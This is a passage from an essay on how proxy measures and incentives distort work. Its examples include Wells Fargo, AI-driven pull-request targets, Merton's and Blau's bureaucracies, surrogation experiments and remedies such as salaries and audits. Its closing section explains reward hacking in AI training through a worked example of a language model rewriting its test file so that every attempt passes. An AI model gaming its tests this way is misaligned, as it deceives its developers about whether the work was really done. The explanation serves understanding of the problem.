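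The bank earned very little from these accounts directly. Only about 190,000 of the 3.5 million incurred fees, and it refunded $6.1 million. Its penalties and settlements came to more than 500 times that amount. In 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to two federal regulators, including the CFPB, and to Los Angeles. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, including $500 million that the SEC, the US securities regulator, collected for investors whom the bank had misled about cross-selling.

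The comparison understates what the bank gained, because it counts only the fees on false accounts. Staff under the same pressure also sold products that people did use, and a rising ratio may have supported the share price. But even if the true gain was a hundred times the refunds, the penalties were still five times that gain. The bank's market value also fell by about $7.8 billion in three drops after the 2016 settlements. Adding this to the penalties could count some of them twice, since the fall may partly reflect investors' expectation of more penalties.

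The people who set the goals also lost a lot, though mostly after years of high pay. According to Wack, in *SEC charges ex-Wells Fargo execs with misleading investors*, Stumpf gave up or had to return about $69 million in pay and later agreed to a $2.5 million penalty. Tolstedt forfeited about $66 million in shares and options. The bank stopped setting sales goals for branch staff in October 2016.

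### Doubling programmers' output

Software companies have a similar chain. They want products that customers will pay for, so they want productive engineers. To measure productivity, they often count pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check before the company merges it into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

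He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the results using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The announcement itself seems to have had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used the AI tools and kept rising with further use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, but some of their other methods give much lower estimates.

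The easiest way to game this target would be to split one change into several small ones. The developers don't appear to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. This is good evidence against the crudest kind of gaming, but length is a weaker measure of effort than it used to be, because an AI tool can write sixty lines about as easily as thirty.

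Checking the code became the bottleneck. Pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The strain extends beyond this company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites other research that found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

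He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. However, a merge is weaker evidence of quality when review is more lenient, and nobody reverses a mistake that they haven't noticed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't cover defects, service failures or how hard the new code will be to maintain. The data also don't show whether customers wanted the new features. Nobody has inspected this code the way researchers could secretly inspect every clock in the Chinese factories.

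Some companies judge employees on whether they use AI at all, a target even further from the goal. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI coding tools. Using AI costs money, and a company can mistake that use for a result. At the company in the study, monthly spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge, rose from $42 to $856 per developer on its main coding tool between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times over the same months. A manager who judged the engineers by token spending would have thought they had improved twentyfold, and an engineer could have raised that measure further by having the tool rewrite the same file repeatedly.

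## When people come to treat the measure as the goal

An engineer who has an AI tool rewrite the same file all afternoon, just to raise his token spending, knows that he is producing nothing customers want. He would stop if his company stopped tracking token spending. But after two years of reading a weekly chart of tokens per developer, his manager may sincerely believe that teams that spend more are better, and may go on believing it after the company drops the target.

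Sociologists call what has happened to her goal displacement, the process by which members of an organisation come to treat a rule or measure as the goal itself. While the reward lasts, people who believe in a measure may behave exactly like people who game it knowingly. To tell them apart, one would have to offer a choice between a higher number and a better result when neither affects their pay. The engineer would choose the better result. The manager would choose the higher number, or would not see that there was a choice. (A similar question arises for a trained AI system, whose learned objective may differ from the score it was trained on.)

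### Officials who never forget a rule

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of goal displacement in a 1940 essay, reprinted in his *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave predictably, so it teaches them devotion to its regulations, and tends to instil more than the work needs, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Officials then start to see the rules as absolute and forget that the rules serve a purpose. They apply the rules even in cases nobody foresaw, and even when doing so defeats that purpose. Merton thought officials seldom fully realise that this is happening.

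Training can have this effect even on people who don't especially revere rules. Merton borrowed the term "trained incapacity" from the economist Thorstein Veblen for skills that become blind spots when conditions change. An inspector who has spent ten years checking small shops for unguarded saws may keep looking for them in a chemical plant and miss the hazards there. Merton also thought officials resist new routines more out of pride in the old ones than to protect their privileges, and he compared them to pickpockets who enjoy a difficult theft despite the risk.

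His main example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence, but the Department of Labor ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition. Years of residence are a proxy for a person's attachment to the country, and in this case a poor one. But the officials also explained that they had no authority to decide the international question of whether the expedition's base was American soil. They may have understood the rule's purpose and felt unable to bend the rule. So although the rule defeated its purpose here, the case is weak evidence that anyone had forgotten that purpose.

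The officials Merton described had secure jobs, pensions, and pay and promotion based on seniority, with no bonuses tied to a score. He argued that this kind of career made them timid and too concerned with following the rules. If he is right, goal displacement can occur even in an organisation that pays flat salaries.

### Promotion by score

An organisation that promotes people on a score can come to treat the score as the goal even if none of its members change their minds. Suppose a labour ministry has 100 inspectors, 20 of whom sincerely think safety work consists of finishing reports. The other 80 would rather spend time at the chemical plant. The ministry promotes anyone who finishes more than 15 reports a week. Ten of the 20 believers do this, but only four of the other 80 do, so 71% of the new supervisors hold a view that only 20% of the inspectors held. These supervisors will train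 the next recruits and judge their work.

The same filter also promotes people who knowingly game the measure, so a ministry full of high scorers may contain many cynics. They too have little reason to tell recruits that the measure is bad, since their own careers depend on it.

Good evidence shows that firms promote people on scores that don't measure what the new job requires. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied sales staff at 131 firms. They found that the firms tended to promote their best sellers, though the best sellers tended to make worse managers. They measured sales and the performance of managers' teams, but not what managers believed. How often this kind of selection displaces a goal is still largely guesswork.

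### Blau's employment agency

Peter Blau, one of Merton's students, wanted better evidence about how bureaucracies worked, so he observed two of them in 1948 and 1949. He spent three months in each, according to Swedberg's *Two Ways of Looking at Theory, Exemplified by The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (2023). One was a federal agency that checked whether employers obeyed a labour law, and the other was a state agency that found jobs for unemployed people. Ridgway's example of the hurried employment interviewers came from Blau's 1955 book about the two agencies.

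When interviewers were judged by how many interviews they held, searching for a suitable vacancy hurt their records because it left less time for interviews. The agency later published statistics on how many job-seekers each interviewer had referred to employers with vacancies. Searching for vacancies now improved interviewers' records, and productivity rose. But interviewers also competed more with one another and neglected the most difficult cases, so the agency gave these cases to a special unit. As Swedberg explains, Blau concluded that a bureaucracy can respond to the harm its own measures cause, a possibility Merton's account had not allowed for.

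Blau also compared two sections of interviewers. Interviewers in one section shared notices of vacancies, while some in the other, more competitive section hid them from colleagues so that they could fill the jobs themselves. Within the competitive section, those who competed hardest made more placements than their colleagues, but the co-operative section as a whole filled a larger share of its vacancies. A supervisor who ranked the competitive interviewers by their statistics would therefore have rewarded the behaviour that was holding the section back. The sections had only a handful of members each and differed in other ways, including job security, so the comparison is suggestive at best. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) cites a later study of Australian workers, which found that people helped each other less when promotion decisions emphasised individual performance.

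The statistics changed conversations with supervisors too. Blau (1957), in *Formal Organization*, reports that the more a supervisor relied on the records, the larger the share of conversations that subordinates started. Criticism they might have resented became an offer to help them improve their records. This made relations more pleasant, but it could also plausibly lead to goal displacement, since someone whose boss always talks to him about his record may come to think of the record as his job.

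Blau's own findings were more mixed. Interviewers became more detached and impartial towards job-seekers, perhaps because liking someone had no effect on their numbers. That would have helped a qualified applicant whom they disliked, but done little for a sympathetic one who was hard to place. Most of what Blau saw also looks like interviewers responding sensibly to how the agency judged them, and we can't tell from it whether they had stopped seeing a difference between a referral and a job.

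### The surrogation experiments

Accounting researchers have run experiments to try to separate belief from self-interest. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, introduced the term "surrogation" for a manager's tendency to act as though a measure were the thing it stands for. For example, a manager whose job is to make customers happier may come to think that the customer survey score is the customers' happiness.

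Choi and colleagues ran two experiments in which people made decisions as managers of a firm that used performance measures to represent its strategy. The managers' pay depended on either one measure of the strategy or several. They were more likely to treat a measure as the strategy itself when their pay depended on that measure alone than when it depended on several.

Managers paid on one measure still tended to treat it as the goal after the researchers removed the incentive, and even after they changed it so that maximising the old measure cost the managers money. Self-interest can't explain this, as it could if the managers were only gaming the measure for pay. Choi and colleagues explain it by attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager trying to judge whether customers are better off might instead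 answer whether the survey score rose.

The benefit of several measures need not contradict Ridgway's doubts about adding more, because the staff he described had to trade off different duties, while Choi and colleagues gave managers several measures of a single goal. If a survey score rises while repeat purchases fall, a manager has to ask what both numbers are supposed to represent, which may be enough to remind him of the goal.

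*Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers treat it as the goal, even without pay tied to it. This experimental result supports Ridgway's claim about measures introduced only for information. The study also supports the theory that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart.

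In *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting* (2019), Jeremiah Bentley found that people whose pay depended on one measure knowingly distorted their decisions to raise it, and that this led them to believe more strongly that the measure drove the result the firm wanted. People feel uncomfortable doing something for money when they think it is useless, and believing that it works removes the discomfort. Both the distortion and the change of belief were smaller when people could explain their decisions in writing.

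In another experiment, Choi and colleagues found that managers were less prone to treat the measure as the goal when they had helped choose the strategy. Just taking part in the discussion did not have the same effect.

These experiments took up a tiny part of anyone's working life, so they show that surrogation can happen but not how common it is in offices. Bill Tayler, one of the researchers, and Michael Harris later argued that surrogation was behind the Wells Fargo scandal, because the bank had replaced its strategy of building long-term relationships with its cross-sell ratio. That may be true of some managers, but a banker who made up a PIN for a card the customer hadn't requested surely knew he wasn't building a relationship. Tolstedt's 2004 email suggests that she could see the difference too, at least then, and a manager who knows that a number is a poor guide can still be afraid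 of missing a target based on it.

Principals, like their agents, come to treat the measure as the goal. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) observes that most businesses treat customers' ratings as a reliable measure of quality, although customers can rate only what they notice right away. A driver can tell at once whether a mechanic was friendly, but may not find out for months whether he fixed the brakes properly.

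Some principals deliberately encourage surrogation. In a study based on 27 executives and mid-level managers, Jeff Reinking and his co-authors found that executives designed dashboards of measures so that the managers below them would treat the measures as the strategy. The managers thought this improved their performance. If a measure is closely aligned with the goal, a manager who simply pursues it may do better than one who keeps questioning it. But he may also keep pursuing it after it no longer tracks the goal.

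### When payment weakens other motives

Inspectors may care about safety before anyone pays them per report. If payment weakens that motive, the number of reports can become their goal. Psychologists and economists have looked for this effect for decades, with conflicting results.

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness, and the number of late parents roughly doubled. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now think of the extra time as something they had bought. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness stayed at the higher level for the remaining weeks of the study. The sample was small and the fine was a penalty rather than a reward, but this is a rare case in which researchers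 observed what happened after a financial incentive was removed.

People may also infer from payment what the principal expects. In an experiment on how honestly agents report their costs, *Think Twice before Going for Incentives* found that a contract rewarding the truth worked as an incentive, but the principal's decision to use it also had a negative effect. One plausible reason is that a principal who pays for honesty suggests that dishonesty is normal.

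Studies of blood donation show that the effect of a reward depends on who is offered it and what it is. In Sweden, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) asked people to take a health examination to become donors. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed, but only 30% did when offered about $7. Letting them give the money to charity removed the effect. Payment had no significant effect on the men. In the United States, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 Red Cross blood drives and found that gifts brought in more donors, though many of the extra donors came from neighbouring drives that offered nothing.

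Reviews of laboratory experiments also disagree. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 studies and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce people's interest in a task. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 and found that people who expected a tangible reward for a task were less likely to continue it by choice afterwards, while praise tended to have the opposite effect. Much of the dispute was about which studies to group together. Interest in a puzzle is a different motive from concern for a worker's safety, so neither review shows how rewards would affect inspectors.

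The Corpus Christi caseworkers' apparent preference for the least employable applicants suggests that other motives can be quite robust at work. Based on the evidence, I think there is a real risk that payment makes people lose these motives, but it doesn't always do so.

### Taking the reward away

Removing a reward should stop people from gaming a measure if the reward was their only reason for doing so. This seems to have been true of the Kenyan teachers, since the gains in test scores disappeared once the prizes ended. Removing the reward may change much less when people have come to treat the measure as the goal.

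The model of the best piece rate can show the difference. Let b be the fee per unit of the measure, as before, w how much an inspector values the measure for its own sake, and c how much he cares about safety. His effort on each task is then

a₁ = (b + w)g₁ + cf₁ and a₂ = (b + w)g₂ + cf₂.

In the earlier case of neglect, f = (1, 3), g = (1, 0) and the second task is the chemical plant. The inspector starts by caring about safety, with c = ½ and w = 0. After some years of being paid by the count, he cares about the count instead, with c = 0 and w = ½.

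| Situation | Fee b | Measure | Value to the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fee | 0 | ½ | 5 |
| Fee, he still cares about safety | 1 | 1½ | 6 |
| Fee, he has come to care about the count | 1 | 1½ | 1½ |
| Fee removed afterwards | 0 | ½ | ½ |

After the fee is removed, the ministry gets a tenth of the value it got before the fee, because nobody goes to the plant. But the measure is the same as it was before the fee, so the ministry would think it was back where it started. The measure also stayed at 1½ while the inspector's motive changed, so the ministry had no warning. I chose the numbers to make the measures match exactly, and a real change of motive would rarely be this complete. Still, a ministry that judges its reform by the same count that caused the trouble could easily miss a partial change.

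Removing the fee also leaves in place everyone who was promoted because of it. Supervisors who believe that safety work consists of finishing reports can keep asking for reports, praising inspectors who finish many, and sending recruits to learn from them.

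## What limits the damage

A ministry should limit the damage from the start, because the harm is hard to undo once inspectors care about the count they are rewarded for. The usual remedies all have drawbacks, and for some jobs the best choice is to reward agents on the measure and accept small losses.

### Paying a salary

In the multitask model, a weak reward, or none, is best when agents might neglect important work that the principal can't measure. Manufacturers seem to have moved in this direction. Piece rates have become rarer in recent decades. *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* (Helper, Kleiner and Wang, 2010) attributes the decline to factories making a greater variety of products to stricter standards of quality and delivery.

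A salary can still be a strong incentive because an agent can lose it, as the tax officials in Madras knew. If a ministry abolishes the $50 fee but still demotes anyone who completes fewer than ten inspections, it keeps much of the pressure on its inspectors.

Very low salaries cause trouble too. The East India Company long paid its officials in India little and let them make fortunes from private trade and gifts. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, told the directors that their representative at Benares had a salary of 1,000 rupees a month and made nearly 400,000 a year in other ways. Cornwallis persuaded them to pay each revenue collector 1,500 rupees a month and banned collectors from trading. He also gave collectors a commission of about 1% on what they collected, so their pay still depended partly on revenue.

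Historians generally credit Cornwallis with making the Company's European officials more honest. But the new salaries were expensive, and Cornwallis, who thought Indians corrupt, shut them out of senior posts. The Indian subordinates who dealt with most taxpayers were still badly paid and had as much reason as before to take bribes.

American governments made a similar change over a much longer period, as Nicholas Parrillo describes in *Against the Profit Motive* (2013). In the early republic, many officials lived on fees from the people they served or on bounties for enforcing the law. Fees made officials too obliging, so that a court paid for each new citizen, for example, had little reason to look closely at applicants. Officials whoLived on bounties were too aggressive in enforcing the law. Customs officers received a share of the fines they imposed, and in 1873 the merchants Phelps,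 Dodge & Co. paid about $271,000 to settle a case in which the government had lost only a tiny fraction of that in duty. Congress ended the customs officers' shares the next year and put federal prosecutors on salaries in 1896.

Ending these payments also had a downside for the public, because an official who lives on fees has a reason to open early and serve everyone in the queue, and an officer with a share of the fines has a reason to chase smugglers. According to Parrillo, lawmakers often accepted weaker enforcement because they hoped people would obey the law more willingly if they trusted the officials. His history is good evidence of why they made the change, but it is much harder to tell how far trust improved.

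A high salary can also deter misconduct by an agent whom nobody can watch, since he loses it if the principal finds him out. Suppose a colonial governor earns £5,000 a year, could earn £3,000 elsewhere, and expects to serve five more years. If the government in London takes a year to learn of his misconduct and dismiss him, he loses £2,000 a year for four years, or £8,000. If a telegraph cable removes the delay, the government can cut his salary to £4,600 and still threaten him with the same loss.

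Hill's working paper *The Agency Problem of Empire* used this reasoning to test whether Britain's Colonial Office relied on pay to control its governors, using their salaries from 1864 to 1910. The order in which colonies got telegraph cables depended mostly on geography, so the timing was largely unrelated to how well governors behaved. Salaries fell by only about £34 a year after a colony was connected, too little to distinguish from chance. Governors also earned less where more settlers died of disease, although a governor who may not live long needs a larger pay premium to have as much to lose.

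Hill concludes that the Colonial Office relied mainly on giving settlers control over domestic policy, starting with Nova Scotia in 1848. Settlers could see what a governor did and complain about it. His evidence that pay didn't change in response to the telegraph is fairly good, but governments are often slow to cut salaries, and an unchanged salary may still have deterred misconduct. His evidence for the settlers' role is mostly a list of colonies and the dates they gained self-government. Settlers also had their own aims, and governors came to side with them against London over loans and the cost of defence.

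The threat of losing a salary deters cheating only among people who expect to keep the job. The Royal African Company, which traded in slaves, paid its agents well, but disease in West Africa was so deadly that almost none of them renewed their contracts. The company therefore relied heavily on bonds, under which a guarantor promised to pay as much as ten times an agent's yearly salary if the agent cheated.

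### Splitting the job

A principal can also keep a strong reward for one task by giving the other task to somebody else. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested grouping easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The labour ministry could pay shop inspectors $50 a report and employ a separate, salaried team for chemical plants. The fee would no longer draw inspectors away from the plants, because the plant team could not earn it.

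Cornwallis did something like this in 1793, when he transferred judicial powers from Bengal's revenue collectors to separate judges. A landholder could then take a dispute with the collector to someone who wasn't responsible for the revenue. In Madras, the revenue officials also controlled the police, so the people they tortured had few places to complain. The provinces differed in too many other ways for the comparison to be a fair test. Bengal's new courts also soon had such long backlogs that the right to sue was often of little use.

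Splitting a job between teams loses information. A shop inspector who smells gas outside a chemical plant gets no credit for telling the team that inspects plants. Someone also has to decide which team gets each case, and if the shop inspectors decide, they can pass on any difficult workshop by classifying it as a plant. The employment agency Blau studied moved its most difficult job-seekers to a special unit, which helps them only if the unit has enough staff.

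Some work can't be divided this way. A school could hire one teacher for arithmetic and another for essays, but it could hardly pay one teacher for pupils' test scores and make another responsible for their curiosity about the same lesson.

### Adding a supervisor's judgement

An inspector may finish only one report in a week but persuade a chemical plant to replace a dangerous valve. A supervisor who knows this could reward him with a discretionary bonus. But a court can't easily enforce a promise to pay for good judgement, so the inspector has to trust his employer to keep it.

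George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy analysed this problem in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994). In their model, a firm that breaks its promise saves the bonus once, but its employees never trust such a promise again, and it has to rely on a formula from then on. Let B be the bonus, G the amount by which the firm does better each year with judgement than with the formula alone, and i the interest rate. The firm keeps its promise if

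B ≤ G / i.

Suppose the bonus is $10,000, trust is worth $1,500 a year and the interest rate is 10%. Breaking the promise would save the firm $10,000 but cost it $15,000 in lost trust, so it pays. Then suppose someone invents a better formula. It would earn the firm $700 a year more if the firm relied on a formula alone, but it adds nothing where supervisors already use their judgement. Trust is now worth only $800 a year, or $8,000 in total, so the firm would break its promise. Employees realise this and stop working for the bonus. The firm falls back on the new formula and ends up $800 a year worse off than before the invention.

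However, even a mediocre formula can help by rewarding part of the effort the firm wants, because the discretionary bonus can then be smaller and the firm is less tempted to withhold it. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, is famous for its piece rates, but for decades it also paid a large yearly bonus based partly on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and co-operation.

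Supervisors' judgement has limits. In *Can Principals Identify Effective Teachers?* (2008), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared head teachers' ratings of their staff with the progress of the teachers' pupils. The heads could generally pick out the best and worst teachers but could hardly tell those in the middle apart. Supervisors also have favourites, and staff may spend time pleasing them instead of working. A bonus based on judgement does little good if the supervisor's own pay depends on the measure it was meant to replace, as it did for many managers at Wells Fargo.

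### Auditors who gain nothing from the answer

Audits make it more likely that someone who falsifies a figure will get caught, but auditors are agents too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to have their pollution audited, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the state's regulator that changed this for a random group of factories. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.

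Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors under the new system reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The reduction matters most, because more accurate reports help the public only if somebody acts on them.

Agents can also move their cheating to places where auditors don't look. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to certainty reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. But villages that were certain to be audited also gave more project jobs to relatives of the officials in charge, which was harder for auditors to object to.

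Auditors would have helped in Phoenix, where the recorded waiting times were false. But to discover that honest inspectors are neglecting the chemical plant, the ministry has to audit something it doesn't pay them for, such as the condition of the machines in a random sample of workplaces.

### Keeping agents guessing

Students who don't know the exam questions in advance have to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham recommended such uncertainty for civil service tests in 1830, and Bevan and Hood proposed it for English hospitals in 2004. Ederer, Holden and Meyer worked out when uncertainty would help in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018).

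In their model, an agent has two tasks, and only he knows which is easier for him. The principal wants him to balance the two. Suppose an inspector can finish 44 units of work a week in shops, 40 at plants, or 22 in shops and 20 at plants if he splits his time equally. If the ministry pays $20 per unit, he earns $880 in shops alone and $840 by splitting his week, so he spends the whole week in shops. A colleague who finds plants easier spends the whole week at plants.

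Now suppose the ministry announces that it will toss a coin after the week's work to decide which kind of unit pays $30 and which pays $10.

| How he spends the week | If shops pay $30 | If plants pay $30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in shops | $1,320 | $440 | $880 |
| Half in each | $860 | $820 | $840 |

The averages are the same as before, but a cautious inspector will probably give up $40 to avoid a 50% chance of earning only $440. The coin toss works even if the ministry doesn't know which task he finds easier.

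The ministry has to compensate inspectors for whatever risk remains, or they will look for steadier work. Ederer and colleagues show that an open scheme is better if the principal already knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough, or if the principal doesn't need much balance between the tasks. Hiding the weights works best when agents are very risk-averse and only slightly prefer one task. It also requires the principal to measure both tasks, because choosing at random between two kinds of inspection report gives inspectors no incentive to perform an important duty that neither report records.

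This result is theoretical, but the gaming it addresses is real. American law schools long knew how *U.S. News* weighted its rankings, and some cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores or created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment rate. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would no longer disclose all the key details of its method. But secrecy also makes it harder for an honest school to challenge a mistake, and a principal who chooses the weights after seeing the results can easily favour friends.

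### When paying for the measure works

Sometimes a strong reward for a simple count achieves what the principal wanted. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) tested such a reward in village schools run by Seva Mandir, a charity in Rajasthan, India. Each school had one teacher and closed when that teacher was absent. Before the experiment, teachers were absent 44% of the time.

Seva Mandir gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day, and the camera recorded the time, which the teacher couldn't alter. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month if they had ten or fewer days that counted, plus 50 rupees for each day beyond ten. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

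Over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% for teachers in the other schools. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests than pupils in the others. By February 2006, 26% of pupils in the camera schools had moved up to government schools, compared with 16% in the others.

The money seems to have mattered more than any feeling of being watched by the cameras. Late in the month, a teacher who had been ill might have no chance of passing ten days, so coming to school would earn nothing extra, though the camera would still record it. These teachers' attendance jumped when the next month began, but attendance didn't jump for teachers who had already passed ten days. The state government later tried a similar scheme for nurses. Absence fell by about half at first. Officials then began to excuse absences, and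 although monitoring continued, absence soon returned to the level in the comparison group.

Attendance was a fairly safe proxy measure in these schools because most of the effort of teaching was getting to school. Lessons followed a routine, and one teacher said he planned the day on his walk to school. Once there, teachers had little to gain by not teaching, and visitors found teachers in camera schools just as likely to be teaching as those in other schools. Paying for attendance might help much less where good lessons take hours of preparation at home.

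Faking a day was also hard, because a teacher had to gather eight children twice, five hours apart. A separate team made unannounced visits and didn't share its findings with Seva Mandir. Duflo and colleagues could compare a visit with the photographs in 1,337 cases, and they found only 54 in which a teacher had left in the middle of the day and come back for the second picture. Because pay didn't depend on test scores, teachers had no financial reason to coach pupils for the tests, so the scores remained a good check on whether pupils had learned more.

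The scheme treated some honest teachers harshly. In 13% of cases, the school was open when the visitor arrived but the day didn't count, often because the photographs were taken too close together. Teachers complained that they got nothing for a day of four hours and 55 minutes.

Safelite, the largest installer of car windshields in the United States, had similar success with piece rates. In 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from hourly wages to about $20 per windshield, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) studied the records of 3,707 installers and found that output per worker rose by 36%. The same person installed about 20% more than before and earned about 10% more. Much of the remaining gain arose because the most productive installers became less likely to leave. The published version (Lazear, 2000) reports a total gain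 of 44% and an increase in profits.

Safelite didn't choose at random which installers would switch to the piece rate first, and new managers had arrived shortly before the change. But Lazear could compare each installer's output before and after the switch and adjust for the month. The gains also grew with time on the piece rate, so novelty is an unlikely explanation. Lazear thought his results refuted the claim that paying people can reduce their output, but they refute it only for windshield installers, whose motives may differ from those of blood donors.

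Safelite's piece rates for installing windshields might have encouraged careless work, but most bad installations soon led to a broken windshield, and Safelite knew who had installed it. The installer had to replace it on his own time and pay for the glass. Suppose careless work saves him $4 worth of time per job but causes one extra breakage in 20 jobs. If each breakage costs him $100, carelessness costs him an average of $5 a job, which is more than it saves. Safelite sometimes gave the unpaid repair to a random colleague at the same shop instead, and colleagues put pressure on anyone who caused too many repairs. If bad work had taken three years to show, many of the installers responsible would have left by then.

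### Why most organisations work at all

Most organisations have nothing like cameras in the classroom and can't trace every defect, but the mail still mostly arrives. In *But that's your job*, Stuart Armstrong suggests this is because officially giving someone a job is surprisingly powerful in itself. He imagines an official in charge of the mail who doesn't care about it, and whose colleagues don't care either. If the mail stops, a rival who wants his position has an excuse to push him out, and his friends will find it hard to defend him.

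The official could invent the delivery figures, but then any subordinate who found out could expose or blackmail him. He is safer using a measure that isn't obviously fraudulent and getting a respectable score on it. So he cheats only a little, and much of the mail still gets delivered.

An inspector may visit a chemical plant that earns him nothing because people expect safety inspectors to visit dangerous places, whether or not their contracts say so, and he would struggle to explain an explosion at a plant he had ignored. Armstrong supports this explanation with an argument and some everyday examples but doesn't test it. A reader replied that many people care whether their work gets done, which fits the caseworkers in Corpus Christi who seemed to prefer the least employable applicants. Each explanation is probably true of some people, and often both are true of the same person.

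These expectations protect a goal only if someone with influence would notice its neglect and object. In Armstrong's story, the people waiting for their mail don't matter to anyone important, and the official has to worry about them only if they riot or find an unexpected ally. A strong target can also change what colleagues expect. At Wells Fargo, a banker who refused to open useless accounts risked more criticism than one who opened them, because his managers had come to see sales as his job.

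### Choosing a remedy

A salary works best where the principal can judge the agent's work directly, while pay for results suits unfamiliar work only if the principal can trust the results. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, gives the example of a construction firm that pays its project manager in Canada mostly a salary, because head office knows how to build there and can tell whether he is doing it properly. Head office knows little about Armenia, so it lets its manager there decide what to do and ties his pay to the project's profit. But if that manager can easily doctor the accounts, paying him on profit may be the worse choice.

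| Remedy | Fits when | Likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or weaker reward | Important work goes unmeasured, and agents will do it willingly or under supervision | Agents do little without a reward, or can lose their jobs over the same count |
| Separate jobs | The tasks need little shared knowledge, and a neutral person assigns the cases | One person has to do both tasks at once |
| Supervisor's judgement | The supervisor sees the work, and the employer needs its staff's trust next year | The supervisor has favourites or gains from the same count |
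| Independent audit | Agents falsify figures, and a checker can find out the truth | The figures are true but the work is useless |
| Hidden weights | The principal can measure every important task, and agents dislike risk | An important task has no measure |
| Strong reward for the measure | The measured action is most of the job, faking it is hard, and bad work soon costs whoever did it | Faking is cheap, or the harm appears late or falls on someone else |

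A ministry may need several of these remedies at once. It could pay its plant inspectors a salary, let an experienced supervisor judge their work, and have outsiders check a few plants each year, while still paying per report for simple shop visits.

These remedies protect people outside the agreement between principal and agent only if the principal cares about them or they can make trouble for the principal. Settlers in the British colonies could complain to members of Parliament, and many eventually got assemblies that could restrain a governor. When Natal gained self-government in 1893, nearly all its voters were white, so most of the people it governed gained no such protection.

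## AI systems trained on a score

A company that trains an AI system on a score changes the system itself. A ministry can change what its inspectors earn from a report, but it has little control over what sort of people they are. Companies therefore can't use some of the remedies that work on people, but they can use others that ministries don't have.

### How the training works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Suppose a company wants a language model to write working programs. The model attempts a task several times, and a grader, in this case a set of automatic tests, scores each attempt. Training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The company repeats this over many tasks.

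Automatic tests can't measure whether an answer is helpful or tactful, so developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model then grades the answers.

Now suppose the language model can edit the file that contains the tests. In 99 attempts out of 100 it tries to write the program, and it succeeds in a fifth of those. In the other attempt it rewrites the tests so that anything passes. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its average score, the ratio of attempts that rewrite the tests to attempts that try to write the program grows fivefold per round. Rewriting the tests goes from 1% of attempts to 20% after two rounds and 86% after four. Over those four rounds, the average score rises from 21% to 89%, while the share of attempts that produce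 a working program falls from 20% to 3%. Real training usually moves in much smaller steps, but it can go in the same direction.

The company is the principal here, the language model is its agent, and the score is a proxy measure for useful programs. Rewriting the tests is reward hacking, and it is much like an inspector recording three floors of one building as three inspections.

### Where the comparison breaks down

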